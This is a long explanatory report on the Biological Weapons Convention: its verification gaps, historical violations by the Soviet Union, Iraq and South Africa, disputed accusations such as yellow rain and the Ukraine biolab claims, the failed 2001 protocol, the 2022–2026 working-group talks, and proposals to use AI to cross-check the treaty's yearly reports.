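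Article II gave members nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. If one member suspects another of a breach, Article V obliges them to consult and cooperate, and Article VI allows a complaint to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. All members of the treaty promise to cooperate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, which became the treaty's depositaries, or official record-keepers, all had that veto from the start. Under Article X, members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, which is much of what the treaty offers poorer countries.

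The treaty provides for no inspectors, and talks on a protocol to add them collapsed in 2001. Since 1987 the parties have been expected to file yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on laboratories, outbreaks and past programmes. This commitment is political rather than legal, and many governments have ignored it.

### The Soviet Union expands its programme

Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s, and Richard Nixon ended the American one in November 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Soviet leaders signed the BWC in April 1972 and then greatly expanded the work. Prominent scientists had persuaded them that the country was falling behind in molecular biology, and a weapons programme was a way to pay for catching up.

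In 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes and factories. It made real vaccines and medicines, which gave it a reason to own almost everything a weapons programme needs. The whole weapons programme, including military institutes, is estimated to have employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom did not know what their work was for.

Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, later wrote that he had taken this for granted. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that the United States had encouraged the belief through a deception operation, feeding the Soviets false reports of a continuing American programme. If Garthoff was right, the United States helped to undermine a treaty it had sponsored. But Soviet leaders had other reasons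 to want the weapons, and the scale of the expansion is hard to explain by false reports alone.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The city had a closed military biological facility, and by early 1980 émigré and Western newspapers were reporting an accident there. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation under Article V of the BWC, whose members were then in Geneva for their first review of the treaty. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

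The lie was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region and people catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, thought the Soviet account plausible. In 1988 Soviet physicians toured the United States and presented it in detail to American scientists, many of whom came away at least half convinced.

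The KGB confiscated hospital records in Sverdlovsk, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the victims' autopsies. They published their findings in 1993. The tissue damage suggested that the victims had inhaled anthrax.

Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and again in 1993. One member, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, interviewed victims' relatives to find out where each person had lived and worked. The team mapped the answers and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip between the military facility and the southern edge of the city during the day on Monday 2 April. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Infected meat would not have sickened people along a straight line downwind of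 a military base. The team published this analysis in *Science* in November 1994 and concluded that the pathogen had escaped from the facility through the air.

Anyone could check the reasoning, unlike that of most intelligence assessments. But the analysis took fifteen years to appear, and the team could work in the city only because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The map alone also couldn't establish whether the Soviet Union had broken the BWC, because the treaty allows a state to keep small amounts of a pathogen for defensive work, and a defensive laboratory can have an accident too.

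### Two defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. He described a programme far larger and more modern than Western analysts had imagined. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush each raised the programme privately with Gorbachev in 1990. They were negotiating over German reunification and nuclear arms, and did not want to weaken a Soviet leader they preferred to his likely successors. Neither government took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action.

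In January 1991, Gorbachev's government let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had moved equipment and rehearsed their answers, and they kept insisting that all the work was defensive, but the visitors left convinced that some of it was offensive.

In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation on a return visit to American sites, and by his account the tour persuaded him that the American programme really had ended. He moved to the United States in 1992 and told the Americans about Biopreparat, where he had been a senior official. Historians treat some of his more dramatic claims with caution because they had to rely on his word, but his account and Pasechnik's agree on the main point.

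Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As Russia's president, he acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and banned further work in a decree that April. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the epidemic.

Wasil and colleagues note that the BWC failed to detect the programme, but the intelligence agencies did somewhat better. The United States asked about Sverdlovsk in 1980 and in January 1984 formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC, nearly six years before Pasechnik defected. It still lacked proof that would convince anyone who did not already distrust Moscow, and it had no idea how large the programme was.

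### Why the visits stopped

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in a joint statement in Moscow to open their non-military biological sites to visits at any time. Visitors could take samples and interview staff. Reciprocal visits to military sites were to follow.

British and American teams visited several former Biopreparat sites over the next sixteen months. In early 1994 Russian teams made visits in turn, including to plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of these plants was on a site where the US Army had built a biological weapons factory during the Second World War. Russian officials treated their visits as a search for American violations, and the companies disliked foreign officials inspecting plants that had nothing to do with weapons.

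The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting the military sites. Russia wanted access to an equal range of British and American facilities, including some in other countries, and its generals did not want to open their own sites. The talks ended without agreement in the mid-1990s. Britain and the United States could have pressed harder, but they also wanted Yeltsin to stay in power and needed Russian help in securing nuclear material. As a result, foreign teams visited the supposedly civilian institutes but never reached the military laboratories that had run the programme from the start.

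### Iraq and the missing growth medium

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. The Security Council had demanded ratification in Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms that April. The resolution also ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with all of these except the nuclear programme, which went to the IAEA. UNSCOM could go anywhere without notice, take documents and samples, question staff and fly its own surveillance aircraft. No arms inspectors before or since have had such powers over a country still governing itself. The ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay in place until the Council was satisfied.

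Even so, UNSCOM needed more than four years to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons. Iraq first declared that it had none, then in August 1991 admitted to some military research, which it described as defensive. That September, inspectors visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, and were told it would make animal feed. They doubted this but had no proof, and the plant stood for nearly five more years.

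UNSCOM's breakthrough came from trade records. It asked foreign companies and governments what they had sold to Iraq, and learned that Iraq had bought around 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, most of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing patients, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the medium had come in drums much larger than a hospital laboratory would order. Inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of it. Iraqi officials said they had distributed the missing medium to regional clinics, which had lost it in riots, and produced documents that inspectors judged to be forgeries.

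Iraq had few innocent explanations left, though the evidence did not show that it had a weapon. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had failed to account for the material and had probably used it to make agents for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced such agents, but it still denied putting them into weapons.

Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found crates holding hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 war. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

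Iraq admitted producing biological agents while Kamel was still in Baghdad, because inspectors could document a discrepancy and had the right to keep asking about it. His defection then brought out the filled weapons and the archive, and Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, argued in August 2002 that it had taught the world more than the inspections had. But the inspectors' right to ask mattered, because Iraq could have ignored a foreign intelligence agency that published the same invoices.

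### The programme that wasn't there

By late 1998 Iraq had stopped cooperating with UNSCOM, which withdrew its staff just before American and British air strikes that December and never sent them back. In early 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Iraq had claimed this for years, and the reports made it easier for other governments to dismiss UNSCOM's findings.

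In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. Much of this judgment relied on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described weapons laboratories on trucks. German intelligence had questioned him, and American agencies had almost no direct access to him. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003. Curveball later admitted that he had made it up.

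Hussein Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks. Western officials often cited his revelations about the programme but seldom mentioned this statement.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC. In under four months they carried out about 700 inspections, some at sites that foreign intelligence had suggested, and found no sign of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1996.

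Iraq had helped cause the mistake. In 1991 it secretly destroyed its biological weapons with no inspectors present and kept few records, so it could not later prove they were gone. Analysts who had seen Iraq lie for four years took every gap in its accounts as a sign of a hidden stockpile. Saddam also wanted to keep Iran unsure about what he still had.

Unexplained quantities pointed to the truth in 1995 but were misleading in 2003. In 1995 UNSCOM knew from the sellers that the growth medium had reached Iraq, and could test each excuse for its disappearance. By 2003 the gaps were mostly missing records of destruction, which one would expect equally whether Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret or kept some. Only more searching could show which was true, and the invasion ended the search before it was finished.

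Other accusations have also held up badly. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were spraying villagers with toxins that refugees called "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists examined yellow spots on leaves from the region and found that they were largely pollen, apparently the droppings of wild bees. Several government laboratories then failed to find the toxins in further samples. The United States never withdrew the charge, and some former officials still defend it. Meselson was persuasive when he doubted his government's claims about yellow rain, but he had been wrong for years to doubt its claims about Sverdlovsk. Neither case should have been decided by which side was usually more honest.

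### South Africa, and some American lapses

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981. A military doctor, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies. Its scientists worked mostly on poisons for assassinating opponents of apartheid rather than on battlefield weapons. F. W. de Klerk's government closed the programme in the early 1990s, as apartheid was ending. American and British diplomats, who had learned of it from intelligence, pressed the government in 1994 for a full account and for safeguards on what was left. Police later arrested Basson on drug charges and found trunks of project documents. The public heard most of the details only in 1998, when the Truth and Reconciliation Commission questioned the scientists in open hearings.

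South Africa's white minority could vote its leaders out but the black majority could not, so the country is hard to class as either a democracy or an authoritarian state. Project Coast was exposed by a change in who held power, as in Russia, though the change in South Africa was far more thorough. Elections among whites had done nothing to expose it.

In 1975 the CIA's director, William Colby, told a Senate committee that agency staff had kept a small store of toxins after President Nixon ordered their destruction. The BWC had been in force for only a few months, and its deadline for destroying stocks had not passed, so the staff had disobeyed the president more than they had breached the treaty.

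A later case is harder to excuse. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, filled with harmless material, to learn how it worked. Government lawyers had approved the project as defensive. Critics argued that Article I allows agents for protective purposes but makes no such exception for weapons, so the purpose of the test didn't matter. The government had also left the work out of its annual confidence-building reports. These projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and nobody has shown that the United States meant to use the device. But American officials would hardly have believed Russia if it had secretly tested a similar bomb and called the work defensive.

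### What the United States alleges now

The most detailed public accusations come from the US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025), which covers 2024. Some of its findings on four countries are much more confident than others.

The State Department assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program and is in violation" of Articles I and II. In its view, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. It points to the continuing renovation of a Defence Ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, which once worked on viruses as weapons, and to a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. Russia has repeatedly stated "nothing new to declare" about biodefence in its yearly reports, which have never listed the Defence Ministry's sites.

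All of this shows secrecy and capacity, but a defensive programme would also need a renovated laboratory, and the public text identifies no current weapon, test or order. The State Department notes that it may hold more information in classified form. Its public judgment has hardened. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*, the department wrote in 2012 that it was "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. By 2021 it said Russia had an active offensive programme, in a passage that members of the US Congress later copied into a bill. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from new intelligence and how much from a greater willingness to accuse Russia.

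Russia rejects the charge. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova, who in 2021 dismissed that year's U.S. findings as "information noise" and said they lacked conclusive evidence. She also accused Washington of hiding its own lapses. According to the State Department, the two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024. That May, the United States imposed sanctions on Russian bodies it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

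The finding that North Korea has an offensive programme and is violating both articles is just as firm. North Korea joined the BWC in 1987 and filed its only confidence-building report in 1990, stating that it had nothing relevant to report. It denies having biological weapons. Almost no outsider can check the finding or the denial, and the public finding again includes more about what the country could make than about what it has made.

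The State Department makes weaker claims about Iran. It believes Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and keeps its civilian and defensive work flexible enough to turn to weapons if its leaders ask. But the department does not know whether the leadership has ordered this, and has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted work from work the treaty would forbid. Because it defines a biological warfare programme as an effort the leadership has approved, it has not accused Iran of having one. Iran denies any wrongdoing, but has filed only two confidence-building reports since 2011, both incomplete.

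The allegations against China mostly concern the past. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and has too little information to say whether China ever destroyed it as Article II requires. It also says that toxin research at military medical institutions "raises concerns" about compliance with Article I, but it does not find a violation. Toxin research can serve medicine or defence as well as weapons, and whether it is lawful under the general purpose criterion depends on facts that the department does not claim to have.

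China joined the BWC in 1984, so any biological weapons it made before then did not violate the treaty, but a programme that lasted until the late 1980s would have overlapped with its membership by a few years. In one passage, the State Department wrongly dates China's signing to 1972. China has filed a confidence-building report every year since 1989, a better record than most members have, but has never acknowledged an offensive programme in them.

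The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) restates China's support for the complete prohibition of all weapons of mass destruction. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about that year's findings, an embassy spokesman called them false and an excuse for containing other countries. Chinese officials could have answered in more detail by meeting American counterparts about the State Department's concerns, but by 2022 they had refused to do so for two years running, according to The Washington Times (2022). The refusals aren't evidence of a weapon, but consultation is the only procedure Article V requires.

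American lists of suspects have changed. According to Arms Control Today, a report covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria. The 2025 edition has no BWC finding on either. The case against Cuba was never strong, and American intelligence became less sure of it within a few years of the original charge. Dropping accusations without proof or apology can make the stronger ones less credible.

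In October 2026 a death at a plague laboratory in Irkutsk, in Siberia, revived the suspicions about Russia. Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* (2026) reported on the incident alongside the American accusations. Plague occurs naturally in parts of Siberia, so institutes there have public-health reasons to study it. An infected worker would show that the laboratory handles plague, but not why. The BWC gives foreign governments no right to inspect the laboratory to find out.

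### Russia accuses Ukraine and the United States

Russia has made the most formal use of the treaty's complaint procedures. In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, it told the Security Council that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief replied that the UN knew of no such programme.

The United States did fund laboratories in Ukraine. After the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon paid for work across the former Soviet Union to secure collections of dangerous pathogens and improve disease tracking, and it signed an agreement with Ukraine in 2005. The dispute is over what the laboratories were for. Storing pathogens in a public-health laboratory does not break any rule, and Russia produced no document that showed work on a weapon.

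Russia demanded a formal meeting under Article V, which took place in Geneva in August and September 2022. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's questions, and most of the governments that took a position supported them or found too little evidence for Russia's claims. The meeting ended without agreement because Russia would not accept the answers. At the only earlier meeting of this kind, in 1997, the parties could not reach a conclusion about Cuba's accusation that an American aircraft had released a crop pest over the island.

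In October Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI in the treaty's history. It proposed that the Security Council set up a commission of its own members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the Western votes against it. Countries such as India and Brazil, which had kept up good relations with Moscow, did not think the evidence was strong enough to vote for the proposal.

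The charge came back in 2026, with help from the US government. On 12 June the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*, 2026). The declassified *BIOLAB Slides* (ODNI, 2026) describe more than 40 laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had "built and supported", the storage there of Soviet-era pathogens, and training in biological containment. Taken at face value, the slides describe the programme that the Pentagon had acknowledged all along.

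Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, checked the declassified evidence linked from the announcement and found no mention of the 120 laboratories or the risky pathogen experiments that Gabbard said she was exposing. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) said the release echoed Russian disinformation. DisinfoWatch, in *Tulsi Gabbard biolab report feeds Russian state anti-Ukraine media narratives*, argued more carefully that many of the details were true but that their arrangement supported a false conclusion.

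Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, immediately called the released documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the BWC, Feshchuk reported in the state news outlet Vesti. Ukraine's government replied that it had already handed over all the data on these programmes during consultations among the treaty's members, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kyiv comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs" in Ukraine* (2026). In September the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, again questioned the military biological work of unnamed countries abroad. He also called for a BWC mechanism to assess scientific advances and examine relevant research, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported.

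Article VI could not have settled this dispute, whichever side was right. Even if Russia had had good evidence against the United States, an American veto would have blocked the inquiry, just as a Russian veto would block one into Sergiyev Posad. A government also risks little by making a weak accusation, because no neutral body has the authority to declare it false.

### Who finds out, and who can prove it

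Insiders gave the fullest picture of the Soviet programme, and no other source came close to establishing its size. But insider testimony is also the easiest evidence to fake. Pasechnik and Curveball were both scientifically trained men who reached the West and told intelligence officers about a secret programme, but only Pasechnik was telling the truth. Pasechnik's details, unlike Curveball's, checked out. He described institutes that visitors could go and see, and a more senior defector later supported his account. American agencies relied on Curveball without a proper chance to question him.

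Intelligence agencies were often right that a country was breaking the ban but poor at judging the size of its programme. They suspected the Soviet Union for years while badly underestimating its programme, and then badly overestimated Iraq's. Errors in opposite directions are hard to correct with a general rule such as "assume the worst", because an analyst who had learned that rule from the Soviet case would have been more likely to overestimate Iraq's programme.

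Trade data worked in Iraq because Iraq had to buy its supplies abroad, from companies whose governments were willing to ask them for records. The method would have revealed much less about the Soviet Union, which could make most of what it needed. It also depends on someone having the right to demand an explanation, since large orders of ordinary laboratory supplies usually have an innocent purpose.

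Independent scientists produced the most persuasive public evidence in the Sverdlovsk case and did the most to discredit the yellow rain charge. They had no secrets to protect, so they could publish their methods and let sceptics check them. But their access was limited, and the Sverdlovsk pathologists could only hide their samples and wait for the political system to change.

Inspectors found none of these programmes without help, but in Iraq only inspectors were able to test the government's story repeatedly until it was no longer credible, and later to look for a revived programme and correctly report finding none. They had those powers because Iraq had lost a war and could not sell its oil. Nobody could impose such terms on Moscow, and the visits to Russian laboratories ended when Russian officials stopped agreeing to them.

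## Why does the ban on biological weapons still have no inspectors?

The governments that wrote the BWC knew it gave nobody the right to inspect anything. Diplomats have since tried to add inspections, and came closest in 2001. There are two common explanations for their failure. One is that compliance can't be verified, because a factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons and an inspector can't reliably tell which it is doing. The other is that powerful governments never wanted inspectors and used the difficulty of verification as a convenient excuse. The difference matters for other treaties because a technical obstacle affects only the technologies that share it, while a reluctant government can block inspections of anything.

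### A cheap promise in 1972

Before Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, his officials had reviewed their military uses. Germs act slowly and drift with the wind, and some can spread back to the attacker's own troops. The United States could also answer any biological attack with nuclear weapons. The officials did not dispute that biological weapons worked, and American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that one aircraft could infect people across a very large area. Meselson and other scientists argued that this effectiveness was a reason to give the weapons up, since such a cheap weapon would mostly help countries that could not afford nuclear bombs. The argument that biological weapons had little military value applied mainly to states that already had nuclear weapons.

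Britain had proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more and would not give up without inspections. British officials accepted that nobody could reliably verify a ban on producing germs, and thought the risk worth taking. Their 1969 draft also banned using the weapons, and would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate an alleged attack without a Security Council vote. The American and Soviet governments dropped both provisions when they agreed on a text in 1971.

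The Soviet government generally refused foreign inspectors, for nuclear treaties as well as biological ones. The United States could have held out for them, as it did over chemical weapons. But it was going to destroy its biological weapons whatever anyone else did, so it seemed to have nothing to lose by accepting an unverified Soviet promise. White House recordings show that Nixon privately dismissed the treaty as meaningless around the time it was signed. The American reasoning was sound only if Soviet leaders also thought biological weapons were useless, and they did not.

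Some governments objected to the lack of verification from the start. France gave it as a reason for not signing, and joined only in 1984. China joined the same year and complained in its accession statement that the treaty had no effective measures for supervision and verification.

### Reports that nobody has to check

The parties agreed on the yearly confidence-building measures in 1986, while the Sverdlovsk dispute was unresolved, and extended them in 1991. The forms cover laboratories, outbreaks, past programmes, current biodefence work, relevant laws and vaccine plants. A government with nothing to add can tick boxes on a single page.

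For most of the treaty's history, fewer than half of its members filed reports in any given year. Around 100 of some 190 members now do. Many of those that don't are small countries with few officials and no biodefence programme, so a missing report is poor evidence of a secret weapon. Filing is not good evidence of compliance either, because the Soviet Union filed reports while Biopreparat was making weapons.

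The treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, collects the reports but has no mandate to judge whether they are true. Members may also keep their reports from the public. The unit started with three staff in 2006 and gained a fourth, temporary post in 2023, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The OPCW employs several hundred people. The draft would raise the unit's staff to seven, train officials to fill in the forms, and encourage governments that struggle with them to submit partial reports first. These changes would probably increase the number of reports but would not give anyone the job of checking them.

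### Twenty-one ways to look

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth and listed 21 possible measures. Some, such as declarations, reviews of scientific publications, trade data, satellite images and samples taken outside a site, work from a distance. Others, such as interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations of staff and permanent monitoring, require people or instruments on the premises.

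The experts assessed whether each measure could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and trade secrets. They found that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying. An audit, for instance, can show that a plant bought growth medium but not that it used all of it for vaccines. Combinations of measures looked more promising. If a country declares a small diagnostic laboratory, satellite images, purchase records and a visit can each reveal a different discrepancy, so a country that cheats has to make all of them match its declaration.

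The final report, in September 1993, cautiously concluded that the measures could, to varying degrees, strengthen confidence that states were complying, which fell well short of promising to catch violators. Around the same time, Britain ran practice inspections at its own drug plants and government laboratories, and reported that visitors could learn a good deal without exposing trade secrets. Because the hosts cooperated and had no violations to hide, the trials were a better test of whether inspections could protect trade secrets than of whether they could detect violations.

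### What the 2001 draft required

A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all the treaty's members, to negotiate a binding protocol. Talks began in earnest in 1995, again under Tóth. Much was still disputed after two years. In papers attached to a procedural report from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), disputed wording appears in square brackets. One sentence on initial declarations has brackets around the new organisation that would receive them, the 60-day deadline, and even the word "verification". In early 2001 Tóth produced a draft of about 200 pages that replaced the remaining disputed wording with his own compromises.

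Governments would have become legally bound to declare past weapons programmes and to report each year on biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain sites that handled listed pathogens.

A new international organisation would have sent small teams to declared sites chosen at random. The hosts would have had about two weeks' notice and decided how much the visitors saw. If a declaration was unclear, the organisation could also have asked questions and proposed a visit to settle them.

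A state that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation, either in the field after an alleged attack or at a suspect facility, declared or not. A facility investigation would have needed majority support in the organisation's executive council. The CWC's rule is much tougher, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it.

### The American refusal

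On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not accept the draft protocol. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, while putting national security and confidential business information at risk. He thought no redrafting could fix it, because an approach borrowed from other arms-control treaties did not suit biology. The Bush administration also wanted to protect the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries that coordinates controls on dangerous materials and equipment. Several governments hoped a protocol would weaken those controls.

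The draft could be both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for honest states, though critics replied that this was hardly possible. A visitor might learn how a company makes its vaccine and still miss a fermenter in an undeclared building. American drug companies had hosted the Russian teams in 1994 and had reason to worry about what visitors might learn. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that favoured arms control, also thought the proposed visits would be too short and involve too few people to find much.

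European governments had a better reply. They wanted to make large civilian sites like Biopreparat's riskier to use as cover and to give governments a lawful way to follow up on intelligence, though they did not expect random visits to uncover hidden weapons. The host's control over access protected trade secrets, and American chemical plants were already receiving OPCW inspectors under similar rules. The United States had also asked for some of the provisions that weakened the draft, including limits on which biodefence sites governments had to declare. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the news about the CIA's copy of a Soviet germ bomb gave critics another explanation of what the United States was protecting.

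Other governments had their own objections. Russia wanted the protocol to include lists of agents and threshold quantities. Many Western negotiators feared this would undermine the general purpose criterion by implying that anything below the threshold was allowed. China and other countries resisted random visits. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others demanded an end to export controls on members of the treaty, and China supported much of this demand. Because the United States refused first, none of them had to say whether they would have accepted Tóth's draft.

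The remaining countries could have finished the protocol without the United States, but they chose not to because it would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry and might have left out Russia and China as well. On the last day of the review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The parties later settled for annual meetings on less divisive subjects. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, the United States also greatly expanded its biodefence work, so it had more to keep secret from inspectors.

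### Ninety per cent agreed

In December 2022, weeks after the Security Council rejected Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine, the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics were peaceful cooperation, scientific change, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries under biological attack, and the treaty's institutions and funding. The group had 60 working days over four years and had to reach every decision by consensus. The 1994 mandate for a protocol remains in place because the parties specified that the new group did not replace it.

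The working group hoped to finish in 2025 but ended that December's session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, measured progress by the share of the draft that delegations had accepted. CBW Events reported that this share rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent in February 2026. Its *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations had formally agreed to 90.6 per cent of the text as of 18 August, and had agreed formally or informally to 93.5 per cent by the end of that week.

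These figures make the talks look closer to success than they were. Governments had agreed to each paragraph only provisionally, so none would be bound by any part of the report if the whole failed. When the August session opened, several delegations publicly objected to wording they had accepted in private, and Meyer asked them why they had sent people to the private talks at all. Meyer had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including sanctions and the role of consensus in any new bodies.

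Delegations agreed in February that the 2027 review conference should create another working group, on verification, open to all members. Going by the October 2025 draft, the group would study compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate suspected violations, and a possible permanent organisation. It too would work by consensus, and would report to the following review conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special one sooner. The first proposal for inspectors since 2001 might therefore not come until nearly six decades after the treaty took effect in 1975, and governments would still have to accept it.

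Much of the argument was over whether verification has to be legally binding. Russia, China and Iran have called for a binding protocol for years, while the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in August. The three authoritarian states were formally asking for a stronger treaty than the United States would accept. Their demands don't show whether Russia would let inspectors into Sergiyev Posad, because they risk little by demanding a protocol that the United States is likely to block, and a government can insist on binding measures alone as a way of opposing voluntary ones.

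The United States also wanted the new group to look only at Articles I and II. Many others wanted verification to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted it to include Article X's promise of scientific exchange. India asked for any system to apply equally to all members. On 21 August the delegations accepted a Dutch compromise modelled on Article I. The compromise listed the subjects for discussion as prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The United Nations transcript of that meeting suggests the compromise passed without objection. This was progress, though the delegations had agreed only on what to discuss.

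Trade was harder to agree on because importing countries want to be able to challenge the refusal of an export licence, while exporters want the final say over goods that might help someone make a weapon. As *BWC Article X* (2025) observes, without a protocol each government decides for itself what Article X requires. Iran, supported by Cuba and Belarus, wanted one paragraph on national export rules to mention Article X by name. The United States objected that this would give the article undue weight, and France, Germany and Japan agreed. India, which was trying to broker a deal with Norway, pointed out that every delegation had said in private that it could accept the wording. After the Israeli and American bombing, Iran also submitted a paper on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

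Russia wanted any new bodies to remain under the control of the five-yearly review conferences rather than the annual meetings. It also pressed the group to consider its proposal, aimed at the United States, that governments report on their military laboratories abroad. China's most visible dispute with the United States was over whether to mention Chinese-backed guidelines for scientists. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events named Russia and Iran as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. But his daily accounts of the August talks show that the United States also held out, at times alone, on outside funding and on the regional and gender balance of experts.

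Meyer told the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil that accusations between the United States and Russia had made the talks harder and that dialogue had been easier even during the Cold War (*Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial para salvar Convenção*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse if the last session failed. Some delegates were already considering the 1925 Geneva Protocol as another forum. The Protocol covers only the use of the weapons, and since the late 1980s the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate alleged use without a Security Council vote. This route avoids the dispute over Article X, but it provides no way to look for a secret factory before an attack.

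The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five working days left and no agreed report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the group to reach consensus that week.

### An AI verification system

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) counted the speech among the signs of new momentum behind the treaty.

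Little of that momentum was visible in Geneva the following year. Guthrie's accounts of the February and August sessions record American views on scope, funding and wording, but no American design for an AI system. Alongside the August session, UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, and the treaty's secretariat held two open discussions, one on scientific tools for the treaty and one on scientific advice for its members. Neither was a follow-up to Trump's plan.

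AI could still help, and the yearly reports are the obvious place to start. They arrive in several languages, and nobody has the job of comparing them. A language model could translate them and check them against scientific papers, job advertisements, building permits and each government's earlier reports. If researchers at an institute publish on dangerous pathogens but their government never lists the institute, an analyst would want to know why. Software could have flagged such omissions years ago, but today's models reduce the work enough for a secretariat of four to manage it.

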